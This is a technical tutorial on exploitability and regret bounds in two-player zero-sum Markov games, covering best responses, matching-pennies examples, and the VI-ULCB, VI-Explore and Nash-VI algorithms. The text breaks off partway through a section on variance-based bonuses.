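# Exploitability bounds for multi-agent reinforcement learning: how much one player can gain by deviating from the learned policies

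## Markov games, best responses and the meaning of exploitability

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of programs that learn by trial and error in an environment they share with other learners. When two such programs compete, the usual goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. Finite training seldom reaches an exact equilibrium, and exploitability measures how far the learned pair is from one. It is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to the best possible reply while the other keeps its learned policy, and it is zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium. An exploitability bound is a theorem stating that, after a given amount of training, the exploitability of the learned policies is with high probability no larger than a certain amount.

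Most of the theory concerns the two-player zero-sum episodic Markov game, which lasts a fixed number of steps. At each step, both players see the current state and choose actions simultaneously, and one player's reward is the other's loss. The state and the two actions determine the probabilities of the next state. Turn-based games such as Go also fit this model. *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bai and Jin, 2020) treats them as games in which the player who is not to move has a single dummy action. Poker does not quite fit, because players cannot see each other's cards, but poker researchers use the same notion of exploitability.

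### The game in symbols

*A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses the following model. An episode has H steps and begins in a fixed state s_1, one of S states. The max-player has A actions and tries to maximize the total reward, while the min-player has B actions and tries to minimize it. If the players choose a and b in state s at step h, the reward is r_h(s,a,b), a number between 0 and 1, and the next state is s′ with probability P_h(s′|s,a,b). The learner does not know P and has to estimate it from play. If it knew both P and r, it could compute an equilibrium, which has zero exploitability, without playing any episodes.

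A policy μ for the max-player gives the probability μ_h(a|s) of taking action a in state s at step h, and the min-player's policy ν likewise gives ν_h(b|s). These are Markov policies, meaning they depend only on the current step and state. In general they need to be random, because an opponent who can predict a move in rock-paper-scissors can always beat it. Turn-based games are an exception because they have a deterministic equilibrium.

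The value V_h^{μ,ν}(s) is the total reward the players can expect from step h to the end of the episode, starting in state s and following μ and ν. Computing it takes one observation: the value of a state is the reward now plus the value of wherever play goes next, averaged over everything that is random. In symbols, with Q for the value once both actions are chosen,

Q_h^{μ,ν}(s,a,b) = r_h(s,a,b) + Σ_{s′} P_h(s′|s,a,b) V_{h+1}^{μ,ν}(s′)

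V_h^{μ,ν}(s) = Σ_{a,b} μ_h(a|s) ν_h(b|s) Q_h^{μ,ν}(s,a,b)

This is the Bellman equation. No reward remains after step H, so V_{H+1} is zero, and we compute the values backwards from step H to step 1.

### Best responses and equilibrium

Now fix μ and let the min-player choose freely. To the min-player, an opponent with a fixed policy is just another part of the environment. Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, puts this as an equivalence: the problem is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent acting in a random world. The same backward calculation therefore solves it, with the average over the min-player's actions replaced by a minimum:

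V_h^{μ,†}(s) = min_b Σ_a μ_h(a|s) Q_h^{μ,†}(s,a,b)

The dagger marks the player who best-responds. V^{μ,†} is the value μ earns against its worst-case opponent, and V^{†,ν} is the maximum value any policy can earn against ν. A policy may have several best responses, as *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) notes, but they all give the same value, so the notation is well defined.

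A Nash equilibrium (μ^⋆, ν^⋆) is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other. In a zero-sum game every equilibrium has the same value V^⋆, called the value of the game. The max-player can guarantee at least V^⋆, and the min-player can prevent the max-player from getting more. For a game with one state and one step (a matrix game), this is the classical minimax theorem. That theorem does not apply directly to games with several steps. Liu and colleagues point out that the value of a policy pair is then in general no longer linear in each player's policy, since a player's action probabilities at step 1 multiply that player's probabilities at step 2.

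The result still holds, and *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) proves it by induction on the number of steps left. Suppose the game with n steps has a value from every state. Then the first step of the game with n+1 steps is a matrix game, whose entries are the immediate reward plus the expected value of the remaining n-step game. The max-player can secure at least the value of this matrix game by playing an optimal mix in it and then playing optimally for the remaining n steps. The min-player can likewise hold the max-player to at most that value. The longer game therefore has a value as well, and both players have Markov policies that achieve it.

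Exploitability is the distance between the two best-response values at the start of the game:

Expl(μ,ν) = V_1^{†,ν}(s_1) − V_1^{μ,†}(s_1)

Adding and subtracting the value of actual play shows what it consists of:

V^{†,ν} − V^{μ,†} = [V^{†,ν} − V^{μ,ν}] + [V^{μ,ν} − V^{μ,†}]

The left bracket is the max-player's gain from switching to a best response, and the right bracket is the min-player's. Neither gain can be negative, because a player can always keep its current policy. So the sum is zero only if both gains are zero, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

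One can also split the same total around the value of the game, as [V^{†,ν} − V^⋆] + [V^⋆ − V^{μ,†}]. These brackets measure how far each policy falls short of an optimal one. The two splits can divide the total differently between the players.

### Matching pennies

Two players each show heads or tails. The row player receives +1 if the coins match and −1 if they differ, and the column player receives the opposite. This is a Markov game with one state and one step, and its value is 0.

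Suppose the row player shows heads 60% of the time and the column player 50%. The coins then match half the time, so the average payoff is 0. But the column player can gain by always showing tails, which wins 1 with probability 0.6 and loses 1 with probability 0.4, an average gain of 0.2 per game. The row player cannot gain by changing strategy, because the column player shows heads and tails equally often. So V^{†,ν} = 0, V^{μ,†} = −0.2, and exploitability is 0.2.

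Measuring each player's gain from deviating attributes the whole 0.2 to the column player, while measuring each policy's shortfall from the value of the game attributes it to the row player, whose policy is the flawed one. In general, if the players show heads with probabilities p and q, exploitability is |2p−1| + |2q−1| and the average payoff is (2p−1)(2q−1). The payoff is therefore 0 whenever one player mixes evenly, no matter how badly the other plays. For example, a row player who always shows heads against an even mix still averages 0, but exploitability is 1.

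Adding a second round makes the example a little more like a real Markov game. Suppose the players play matching pennies again only if their coins matched in the first round, and otherwise the episode pays nothing more. In each round, the row player still shows heads 60% of the time and the column player 50%. We can find the column player's best response by working backwards. In the second round, it shows tails, which gives the row player −0.2 on average. If it also shows tails in the first round, the row player loses 1 with probability 0.6, and with probability 0.4 wins 1 and goes on to the second round, worth −0.2. The total is −0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = −0.28. Showing heads in the first round would give the row player +0.08, so tails is better for the column player. Exploitability is now 0.28, made up of 0.2 for the flaw in the first round and 0.4 × 0.2 for the flaw in the second.

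The weight 0.4 is the chance that the deviating player reaches the second round, but under the learned policies the players reach it half the time. Exploitability therefore weights each mistake by how often a best responder would encounter it, while a learner that observes only its own games sees a different mix of states. Any proof of a bound has to account for this mismatch.

### Why a high win rate says little

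A win rate estimates V^{μ,ν}, the result of play against one particular opponent, and this term cancels in the formula for exploitability. Win rates are an even worse guide to exploitability in self-play, where one learning procedure controls both players, because the opponent is likely to share the policy's blind spots. For example, two copies of a program that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors will always draw, but either could win every round by switching to paper. With payoffs of ±1, their exploitability is therefore 2, the largest the game allows.

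*Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) shows the effect in a less contrived game, a simple version of soccer on a 4×5 grid. Some players used Q-learning, a single-agent method that estimates each action's long-run value and takes the best. Others used minimax-Q, a variant that assumes the opponent will choose the action that hurts the player most. A Q-learner trained against another Q-learner won 99.5% of its completed games against random play and 76.3% against a hand-built policy, the highest rates of the four policies compared.

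Littman then froze each policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. The same Q-learner won none of its 1,200 completed games against its challenger. Q-learning settles on deterministic policies, and in this game every deterministic attack has a perfect defence. The policy from minimax-Q self-play had won only 53.7% of its games against the hand-built opponent, yet it won 37.5% against its own challenger. Littman judged it beatable "but only barely so", which seems generous given that an equilibrium policy would break even. The challengers trained for only a million steps, so an exact best response might have done even better.

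Worst-case performance is the right standard for a policy whose future opponents are unknown, and *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Loftin, Saha and colleagues, 2021) uses it after self-play for this reason. However, exploitability does not measure how well a policy punishes weak play. An equilibrium player in matching pennies earns nothing on average from an opponent who always shows heads. In Littman's soccer, the Q-learner trained against random play completed 11,300 games against that opponent and won nearly all of them, while the minimax-Q policies completed 6,500 and 7,200. A policy with low exploitability is hard to beat, but a win rate is still needed to show how much it wins from ordinary opponents.

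### Regret over many episodes

A learner plays a different pair of policies (μ^k, ν^k) in each episode k. Its regret over K episodes is the sum of their exploitabilities:

Regret(K) = Σ_{k=1}^{K} [V_1^{†,ν^k}(s_1) − V_1^{μ^k,†}(s_1)]

Bai and Jin stress that this is a demanding notion, because the best response is chosen anew against each episode's policies. If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes K, average exploitability goes to zero. For example, if regret grows like √K, four times as many episodes halve the average. A further step is needed to get from a small average to a single pair of policies close to equilibrium.

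Regret can also mean a shortfall in payoff, which is easy to confuse with summed exploitability. *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (2026) defines player 1's regret as the sum of the differences between the equilibrium payoff and the actual payoff, so player 2's regret is the negative of player 1's. If one player plays heads 60% of the time and the other 50% in 1,000 episodes of matching pennies, this payoff regret is 0, while the summed exploitability is 200. A bound on payoff regret in self-play therefore would not by itself show how exploitable the policies are.

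### Conventions that differ between papers

Papers define exploitability differently enough to make their published numbers hard to compare. Liu and colleagues use the sum of the two players' gains, as does *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022). *OpenSpiel* (2019) calls that sum NashConv and reserves "exploitability" for the sum divided by the number of players. Fan and Farina also use the average in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) defines the exploitability of a pair of policies as the larger of the two players' gains.

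For the sum and the average it makes no difference whether one measures each player's figure from the current payoff, as *OpenSpiel* does, or from the value of the game, as *Approximate exploitability* (2020) does. For the maximum it can. Matching pennies shows all the versions side by side, first with the players at 60% and 50% heads and then with both at 60%:

| Measure | 60% and 50% | 60% and 60% | Relation to the sum |
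|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of gains | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
| Average over players | 0.1 | 0.2 | half the sum |
| Largest gain over the current payoff | 0.2 | 0.24 | between half the sum and the sum |
| Largest shortfall from the game's value | 0.2 | 0.2 | between half the sum and the sum |

With n players, the largest gain lies between the average gain and the sum of the gains, which is n times the average. For an ε-Nash equilibrium, Liu and colleagues require the sum to be at most ε, whereas *OpenSpiel* requires each player's gain to be at most ε, which allows a sum of up to 2ε in a two-player game. The number of episodes in the theorems usually grows like 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples that number.

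Exploitability also depends on the scale of the payoffs. The theorems assume rewards between 0 and 1, so exploitability is at most H. Matching pennies has half the exploitability with payoffs of 0 and 1 that it has with payoffs of −1 and +1. Poker results are often given in milliblinds per hand, where a milliblind is a thousandth of the big blind, a compulsory opening bet. For learned Markov games, the standard choice is the sum of the players' gains from deviating, and "exploitability" without qualification means this sum.

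### Where the subject came from

The model is older than reinforcement learning. In *Stochastic Games*, Shapley (1953) studied finite two-player zero-sum games with some chance of stopping at every step. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game*, he showed that these games have a value and found a procedure for computing it. Littman introduced the model to machine learning in 1994 as Markov games and, according to his *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, learned only later of the older name and of convergence results that predate Markov decision processes. Minimax-Q had no guarantee for a finite amount of data. R-max (2002) had one, but Bai and Jin consider it weaker than a regret bound and note that it does not directly yield a self-play method. Work between 2017 and 2019 either assumed that each player could always reach every state whatever the other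 did, or gave the learner a simulator that could sample any state on request. In 2020 Bai and Jin dropped both assumptions and proved the first self-play bound in which regret grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

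## How visit counts bound the gain from deviating

Bai and Jin's 2020 algorithm is called VI-ULCB (value iteration with upper and lower confidence bounds). Value iteration is the backward calculation from step H to step 1, here with estimated transition probabilities instead of the true ones. Before every episode, VI-ULCB uses all the data so far to compute an upper and a lower value for each state and step. It then picks a pair of policies, plays one episode with them and updates its counts.

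With high probability, the distance between the upper and lower values at the start of the game is at least as large as the exploitability of the policies in use. The distance shrinks as the counts grow, so adding it up over the episodes bounds the regret. The theorem states that, for some constant C and with probability at least 1 − p,

Regret(K) ≤ C √(H³S²ABTι), where ι = log(SABT/p)

Since T = KH, the right side equals C·H²S√(ABKι). The theorem allows an adversary to choose each episode's starting state, but a fixed s_1 makes the derivation simpler.

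### Estimates and bonuses

The visit count N_h(s,a,b) is the number of earlier episodes in which the players were in state s at step h and chose actions a and b. The estimated transition probability P̂_h(s′|s,a,b) is the fraction of those visits after which play moved to s′. Rewards are deterministic in this model, so one visit is enough to learn r_h(s,a,b), and only the transition probabilities remain uncertain.

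The value calculation uses the transition probabilities only inside averages of the form Σ_{s′} P_h(s′|s,a,b) V(s′), where V gives each next state a value between 0 and H. If V is fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent draws, bounds the error in the estimated average after t visits by about H/√t, so four times as many visits halve the bound.

Unfortunately, the functions that matter are not fixed in advance. One of them is the value of a best response to ν^k, the min-player's policy in episode k, and the algorithm computed ν^k from the same data that produced P̂. Bai and Jin therefore ask for an estimate that is accurate for every possible value function at once. They lay a fine grid over these functions and apply Hoeffding's inequality to each grid point. A value function is a list of S numbers, so the number of grid points grows exponentially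 with S. Covering them all costs a factor equal to the logarithm of their number, roughly S, under the square root. With high probability, then, every V, every state and joint action, and every step and episode satisfy

|Σ_{s′} [P̂_h(s′|s,a,b) − P_h(s′|s,a,b)] V(s′)| ≤ β_t, where β_t = c√(H²Sι/t)

Here t is the visit count, c is a constant, and β_t is the bonus. Liu and colleagues later used a smaller bonus, which removes a factor of S from the number of episodes needed.

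VI-ULCB adds the bonus to one estimate and subtracts it from the other:

Q_h^up(s,a,b) = min{ r_h(s,a,b) + Σ_{s′} P̂_h(s′|s,a,b) V_{h+1}^up(s′) + β_t, H }

Q_h^low(s,a,b) = max{ r_h(s,a,b) + Σ_{s′} P̂_h(s′|s,a,b) V_{h+1}^low(s′) − β_t, 0 }

A joint action that the players have never tried in a state gets the extreme values H and 0. The bonus cannot improve on these values until β_t falls below H, which happens only once t exceeds S, or later with the constant and the logarithm included.

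### Policies that are greedy together

A single agent can explore efficiently by acting greedily on its upper estimates. Either the chosen action is as good as it looked, or the agent collects data that lowers the estimate. Bai and Jin point out that this rule is not well defined for two players, because the max-player's best action under Q^up depends on the min-player's action, and the min-player's best action under Q^low depends on the max-player's.

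VI-ULCB therefore looks, in each state, for a pair (μ,ν) in which each player is greedy given the other's choice. Leaving out the state and step, the conditions are

Σ_{a,b} μ(a)ν(b) Q^up(a,b) = max_{a′} Σ_b ν(b) Q^up(a′,b)

Σ_{a,b} μ(a)ν(b) Q^low(a,b) = min_{b′} Σ_a μ(a) Q^low(a,b′)

The two left sides become V^up and V^low for that state, and the calculation moves back one step. Such a pair of policies always exists because it is a Nash equilibrium of a matrix game. This matrix game is general-sum (one player's gain need not equal the other's loss) because the players' payoffs come from different matrices, although the underlying Markov game is zero-sum.

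To see how the rule leads to exploration, consider a game with one state and one step, where the max-player chooses Top or Bottom and the min-player chooses Left or Right. The players have tried three of the four joint actions so often that the bonuses for those actions are negligible.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Bottom | 0.5 | never tried (true reward 1) |

The untried entry has an upper value of 1 and a lower value of 0. Under the lower values, Right is better for the min-player whatever the max-player does. Under the upper values, Bottom is the max-player's better reply to Right, since 1 is greater than 0.4. The jointly greedy pair is therefore Bottom and Right, the one joint action with no data, and the game's upper and lower values are 1 and 0. The true best-response values lie within these bounds. A max-player who knew the rewards would earn 1 against Right,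 and a min-player who knew them would limit a max-player who plays Bottom to 0.5. Exploitability is therefore 0.5, while the distance between the upper and lower values is 1.

### The bracket around the best responses

The central claim of the proof is that this always happens. With high probability, for every episode, step and state,

V_h^low(s) ≤ V_h^{μ^k,†}(s) and V_h^{†,ν^k}(s) ≤ V_h^up(s)

The lower half mirrors the upper half, so it is enough to prove the upper one. The argument runs backwards from the end of the episode. After step H every value is zero, and the claim holds trivially. Suppose that it holds at step h+1. If Q_h^up(s,a,b) equals H, it is certainly high enough, because no policy can earn more than H. Otherwise, subtracting the Bellman equation for the best response from the definition of Q^up gives

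Q_h^up − Q_h^{†,ν^k} = Σ_{s′} P̂_h [V_{h+1}^up − V_{h+1}^{†,ν^k}] + Σ_{s′} [P̂_h − P_h] V_{h+1}^{†,ν^k} + β_t

The first sum is an average of differences that are not negative, by the assumption about step h+1. The second sum is at least −β_t, by the accuracy of the estimates, and the bonus cancels it. So Q_h^up is at least Q_h^{†,ν^k} for every joint action. It remains to get from Q to V:

V_h^{†,ν^k}(s) = max_{a′} Σ_b ν_h^k(b|s) Q_h^{†,ν^k}(s,a′,b) ≤ max_{a′} Σ_b ν_h^k(b|s) Q_h^up(s,a′,b) = V_h^up(s)

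The final equality holds because the policies are jointly greedy. If μ^k were not greedy against ν^k, the upper value could be lower than what the max-player can earn by deviating.

Bai and Jin remark that upper and lower values that bracket only V^⋆, the value of the game, cannot deliver the regret bound. A single agent needs only an upper bound on the optimal value, because its shortfall is the optimal value minus the value of the policy it is playing, which it can estimate from its own data. In a game, the value to subtract is the policy's value against an opponent who never appears during training.

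In the same small game, solving the upper and lower matrices as two separate zero-sum games gives a narrow bracket on the value but policies whose exploitability is much larger than the bracket's width. In the upper game, the max-player can secure 0.5, for instance by playing Bottom. In the lower game, the min-player can hold the max-player to 0.4 by playing Right. The bracket from 0.4 to 0.5 is correct, since the value of the true game is 0.5. But the policies are still Bottom and Right, with an exploitability of 0.5, five times the width of the bracket.

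*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) analyzes an optimistic version of Nash Q-learning, which updates its estimates after each move without building a model of the transitions. Its upper and lower values bracket V^⋆, and the average distance between them shrinks like √(H⁵SAB/K), so about H⁵SAB/ε² episodes are enough to learn the value of the game to within ε. Bai and colleagues stress that the policies played during learning may still be far from equilibrium, so they had to construct a different pair of policies from the algorithm's history.

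### Bonuses along the path of play

The bracket implies that the exploitability of (μ^k,ν^k) is at most V_1^up(s_1) − V_1^low(s_1). VI-ULCB averages both values over the same pair of policies, so the gap in a state is the average gap between Q^up and Q^low over the joint actions that the players choose there. For each joint action,

Q_h^up − Q_h^low ≤ Σ_{s′} P̂_h [V_{h+1}^up − V_{h+1}^low] + 2β_t ≤ Σ_{s′} P_h [V_{h+1}^up − V_{h+1}^low] + 4β_t

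The first two bonuses come from the definitions of Q^up and Q^low. The other two pay for replacing the estimated probabilities with the true ones, once for V^up and once for V^low. The gap in a state is therefore at most four bonuses plus the expected gap in the next state. Repeating this over H steps gives

Expl(μ^k,ν^k) ≤ E[ Σ_{h=1}^{H} 4β_t ]

where t is the visit count at step h for the state and joint action that come up there, and the expectation runs over an episode in which both players follow their learned policies.

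The right side of this inequality contains only states that the learned policies visit, which is surprising because a best responder meets a different mix of states. The bound still holds because the value estimates are optimistic. If the max-player could deviate towards a part of the game that the players have hardly explored, the upper values there would be high, so a greedy μ^k would already go there unless another option had an upper value at least as high. The same holds for the min-player and the lower values. Any large gain that is still possible given the data therefore produces a large gap between the upper and lower values at states the learned policies visit, and the learner never has to train a separate opponent to find it.

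### Adding up over episodes

The regret is now at most the sum of these expected bonuses over all episodes. The bonuses encountered in play differ from their expected values by chance. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality to sequences where each draw may depend on earlier ones, these differences sum to at most order H√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is smaller than the final bound, so we only need to sum the bonuses encountered in play.

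Group them by step, state and joint action. A combination that the players visit N times contributes bonuses proportional to 1/√1, 1/√2 and so on up to 1/√N. (The bonus at each visit really uses the count before that visit, which changes the sum by less than 1.) Comparing the sum with the integral of 1/√t gives

Σ_{t=1}^{N} 1/√t ≤ 2√N

Each step has SAB combinations of a state and a joint action, and their counts add up to K, because every episode visits exactly one of them. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

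Σ_{s,a,b} √N_h(s,a,b) ≤ √(SAB·K)

with equality when all the counts are equal. Multiplying by the H steps and by the factor √(H²S) in the bonus, and leaving out constants and logarithms, we get

H · √(H²S) · √(SABK) = H²S√(ABK) = √(H³S²ABT)

which is the theorem. One factor of H comes from the number of steps and the other from the range of the values. The factor S is the product of two square roots, one from the number of combinations to visit and one from the size of the bonus.

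### Counting visits in a small game

With S = 10 states and A = B = 4 actions, each step has 160 combinations. Suppose that the players complete K = 16,000 episodes. Here is the sum of 1/√t at one step for several ways in which the visits could fall:

| Distribution of the 16,000 visits | Sum of 1/√t |
|---|---|
| Evenly over all 160 combinations | about 2,970 |
| One state reached in 1% of episodes, the rest even | about 2,900 |
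| Evenly over the 16 combinations of a single state | about 990 |
| All on one combination | about 250 |

The bound 2√(SABK) is 3,200 for every distribution, so it is nearly exact in the first row and more than twelve times too large in the last.

The sum is largest when play is spread evenly over many combinations, because the early visits to each combination add the most. The first visit adds 1 and the hundredth adds 0.1. Dividing the same number of visits evenly among m combinations instead of one multiplies the sum by about √m, which is why the bound contains the square root of SAB. Regret can therefore be much lower than the bound in a game where good play stays within a few states, but the theorem also has to cover games where play inevitably visits every combination.

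The second row of the table shows the rarely reached state, which has 160 visits, ten for each joint action. The learner's estimates are much less certain there, and the average term is 0.50, against 0.18 in the other states. The state still contributes only about 80 out of 2,900, because play seldom reaches it. In general, a state that play reaches in a fraction q of the episodes contributes at most 2√(AB·qK), which goes to zero as q does.

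The bracket prevents an opponent from steering the game at will into a neglected state that matters. If the min-player could force the game into a state with low counts, the low value there would lead the min-player's own learned policy to visit it, and its counts would soon grow. States remain rarely visited when the dynamics seldom lead to them, or when neither player has anything to gain there even under the most favourable estimate consistent with the data.

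The bound is weak when there is little data. With H = 10, and without constants and logarithms, the average exploitability over K episodes is at most 4,000/√K. At 16,000 episodes that is about 32, which is uninformative because exploitability can never exceed 10. The bound reaches 10 at 160,000 episodes and 1 at 16 million. In general, it reaches ε at H⁴S²AB/ε² episodes. For 16,000 episodes and p = 0.01, the logarithm ι is about 22, which multiplies the bound by a further 4.7. The theorem is therefore much more informative about how exploitability shrinks as K grows than about how many episodes a particular game will need.

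The bound shrinks when the learner keeps fewer separate counts. In a turn-based game, a state has at most max(A,B) joint actions instead of AB, and Bai and Jin's bound for the same algorithm improves to √(H³S²(A+B)T). If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the learner can pool its counts across steps. *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* assumes this, and its bound of HS√(ABHK), again without logarithms, is smaller than H²S√(ABK) by a factor of √H.

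In that paper's algorithm, each player randomly draws a game that is plausible given its data and plays an equilibrium of it, without using bonuses. The analysis still relies on a confidence margin of order √(S/t) and the same kind of sum over counts. It bounds payoff regret rather than summed exploitability, so it doesn't need upper and lower bounds on the best-response values. In the paper's experiment, a chase on a 3×3 grid, payoff regret stayed close to zero when both players learned in the same way, which shows only that they were evenly matched.

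### An equilibrium that is hard to compute

VI-ULCB may need few episodes and still take an impractical amount of computing time, because before every episode it has to solve a general-sum matrix game for each state and step. Linear programming solves zero-sum matrix games in polynomial time, but Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) proved in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* that finding an equilibrium of a two-player general-sum game is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, and a polynomial-time method for any PPAD-complete problem would give one for every problem in the class. Researchers conjecture that no such method exists.

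Finding an equilibrium can remain hard even when a small error is allowed. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) traces how the hardness results grew stronger. The earliest covered four-player games with exponentially small errors, and later ones covered two-player games with errors as large as one over a polynomial in the size of the game. These results left open whether a fast method exists for a fixed, constant error. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) starts its hardness proof from the two-player result.

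Bai and Jin's proof still works if the matrix games are solved approximately, as long as each one inflates the gap between the upper and lower values by a factor of at most 1 + 1/H. Over H steps the inflation compounds to at most (1 + 1/H)^H, which is always below 2.72, so the regret bound changes only by a constant factor. But Bai and Jin cite a result of Daskalakis that approximating an equilibrium is itself PPAD-complete.

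How much the difficulty of computing a Nash equilibrium matters depends on the number of actions. With four actions per player, a program can check all 225 pairs of action subsets that the two players might mix over. For larger games, Bai and Jin note that the Lemke–Howson algorithm usually finds a solution quickly. However, Chen and colleagues proved that small random changes to the payoffs do not make the problem easy unless all of PPAD is easy for randomized algorithms, which suggests that the hard cases are not limited to a few unusual payoff matrices.

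There is a neat way out, which Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium*, found in the same year. The bracketing argument never needs the policies to be an exact equilibrium. It uses only one direction of the first greediness condition, that V^up is at least what any fixed action of the max-player would earn against ν under the upper values, and the mirror image for the min-player. A coarse correlated equilibrium has this property. It is a joint distribution π over pairs of actions, and for the max-player it satisfies

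Σ_{a,b} π(a,b) Q^up(a,b) ≥ max_{a′} Σ_b ν(b) Q^up(a′,b), where ν(b) = Σ_a π(a,b)

These conditions are linear in π, so linear programming finds a solution in polynomial time. The players may have to coordinate their random choices while they collect data, which is possible in self-play because one procedure controls both. Exploitability then refers to the two separate policies in which each player draws its action independently from its marginal of π.

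Liu and colleagues adopted the same technique, as did Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) in *Transformers as Game Players*. The latter construct a transformer, the neural network architecture behind large language models, that runs VI-ULCB on the record of play it receives as input, with an approximate solver for coarse correlated equilibria in place of the Nash solver.

### Exploring first

Bai and Jin addressed the computational problem with a second algorithm, VI-Explore, which separates learning the game from playing it. It first ignores the game's rewards and, for each state and step, substitutes an artificial reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. It then treats the two players as a single agent with AB actions and runs a standard single-agent algorithm, which learns to reach the chosen state as often as the game permits. After doing this for every state and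 step, VI-Explore plays policies drawn at random from those it has collected and estimates the transitions and rewards from the results.

With enough of this data, the estimated value V̂^{μ,ν} of every pair of policies lies within ε/2 of its true value. VI-Explore then computes an equilibrium (μ̂,ν̂) of the estimated game. Both players now use the same matrix at every step, so each matrix game is zero-sum and easy to solve. The bound on exploitability takes one line. All values are at s_1:

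V^{†,ν̂} ≤ V̂^{†,ν̂} + ε/2 = V̂^{μ̂,†} + ε/2 ≤ V^{μ̂,†} + ε

The equality holds because an equilibrium has zero exploitability in the game it was computed for. No bracket is needed because the estimates are accurate for every pair of policies, including pairs that contain a best response. However, the learner must explore the whole game as thoroughly as it can, including parts that a sensible player would avoid.

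For small ε, the exploration takes on the order of H⁵S²AB/ε² episodes. The policies may be as bad as possible during exploration, so each of these episodes can add up to H to the regret, while each later episode adds at most ε. A smaller ε therefore requires more exploration but lowers the limit on the regret of every later episode. The bound on total regret is smallest when ε is proportional to K^(−1/3), and it then grows like T^{2/3}. Bai and Jin's full bound has the leading term (H⁵S²ABT²)^{1/3}. Under this bound, a thousand times as many episodes reduce the average exploitability by a factor of 10, compared with about 32 under the bound for VI-ULCB.

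If the goal is only a good final pair of policies, and exploitability during training doesn't matter, VI-Explore needs H⁵S²AB/ε² episodes and VI-ULCB needs H⁴S²AB/ε². VI-Explore is then worse by only a factor of H, and it ends with one definite pair of policies. This comparison is often the relevant one in a simulator, where nobody exploits the learner during training.

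## Why the bound grows with the number of states

VI-ULCB needs on the order of H⁴S²AB/ε² episodes, so doubling the number of states quadruples the number of episodes. One factor of S comes from counting visits separately in every state. The other comes from the √S in every bonus, which Bai and Jin needed because their estimates had to be accurate for every possible value function.

A lower bound of order H³S(A+B)/ε² episodes applies to every method, so none can avoid the factor that comes from counting. The factor in the bonus comes only from a conservative proof, and Liu and colleagues removed it from the leading term with an algorithm called Nash-VI (optimistic Nash value iteration).

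### Splitting the estimation error

The bonus has to cover the error in the estimated average of V^{†,ν^k}, the value of a best response to ν^k. This function depends on the same data as the estimates. A single agent doesn't have this problem because it needs an upper bound only on the optimal value, which the environment determines before any data is collected.

A zero-sum game also has a value function that no data can change, namely V^⋆, the value of the game from each state. Liu and colleagues therefore split the error in two:

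Σ_{s′} [P̂_h − P_h] V_{h+1}^{†,ν^k} = Σ_{s′} [P̂_h − P_h] V_{h+1}^⋆ + Σ_{s′} [P̂_h − P_h] (V_{h+1}^{†,ν^k} − V_{h+1}^⋆)

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the sum with V^⋆ by a term of order √(H²ι/t). The remaining sum contains the difference V^{†,ν^k} − V^⋆, which still depends on the data but is small. Both functions lie between the lower and upper values, so they differ by at most the gap G(s′) = V_{h+1}^up(s′) − V_{h+1}^low(s′), which shrinks as the learner improves.

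To use this, we need the error in each single transition probability. Bernstein's inequality, which is tighter than Hoeffding's for unlikely events, bounds it by a constant times √(P̂(s′)ι/t) + ι/t. The square root is at most P̂(s′)/H + Hι/t, because the geometric mean of two numbers never exceeds their arithmetic mean. Multiplying by G(s′), which is at most H, and adding over the S possible next states gives

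|Σ_{s′} [P̂_h − P_h] (V_{h+1}^{†,ν^k} − V_{h+1}^⋆)| ≤ c [ (1/H) Σ_{s′} P̂_h(s′|s,a,b) G(s′) + H²Sι/t ]

Nash-VI uses two bonuses that match these bounds:

β_t = c(√(H²ι/t) + H²Sι/t) and γ = (c/H) Σ_{s′} P̂_h(s′|s,a,b) G(s′)

The algorithm adds both bonuses, β_t and γ, to the upper estimate and subtracts both from the lower one. β_t still depends on the number of states S, but S now appears in a term that scales as 1/t instead of 1/√t. The extra bonus γ widens the gap between the two estimates by a factor of about 1 + c/H at each step. Over H steps this compounds to a constant factor, so γ does not change the order of the bound.

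With S = 10 and H = 5, and without constants, logarithms and γ, the two algorithms' bonuses compare as follows:

| Visits t | VI-ULCB: H√(S/t) | Nash-VI: H/√t + H²S/t |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.58 | 3.00 |
| 2,500 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.050 | 0.018 |

Nash-VI's bonus is the larger of the two for about the first 530 visits and the smaller one after that. Over N visits, the 1/√t terms sum to about 2√N, but the 1/t terms sum to only about log N. The part of β_t that contains S therefore adds about H³S²ABι² to the regret, an amount that hardly grows with the number of episodes.

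### Bonuses that follow the variance

With this bonus, Nash-VI needs about H⁴SAB/ε² episodes for small ε. A further change reduces this by a factor of H. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case at every step, in which the value of the next state is equally likely to be 0 or H, but this worst case cannot occur at all H steps of an episode. For example, if a coin toss at the first step decides whether every later step gives a reward of 1 or 0, the value of the next state has a variance of about H²/4 at the first step and zero at every later step.

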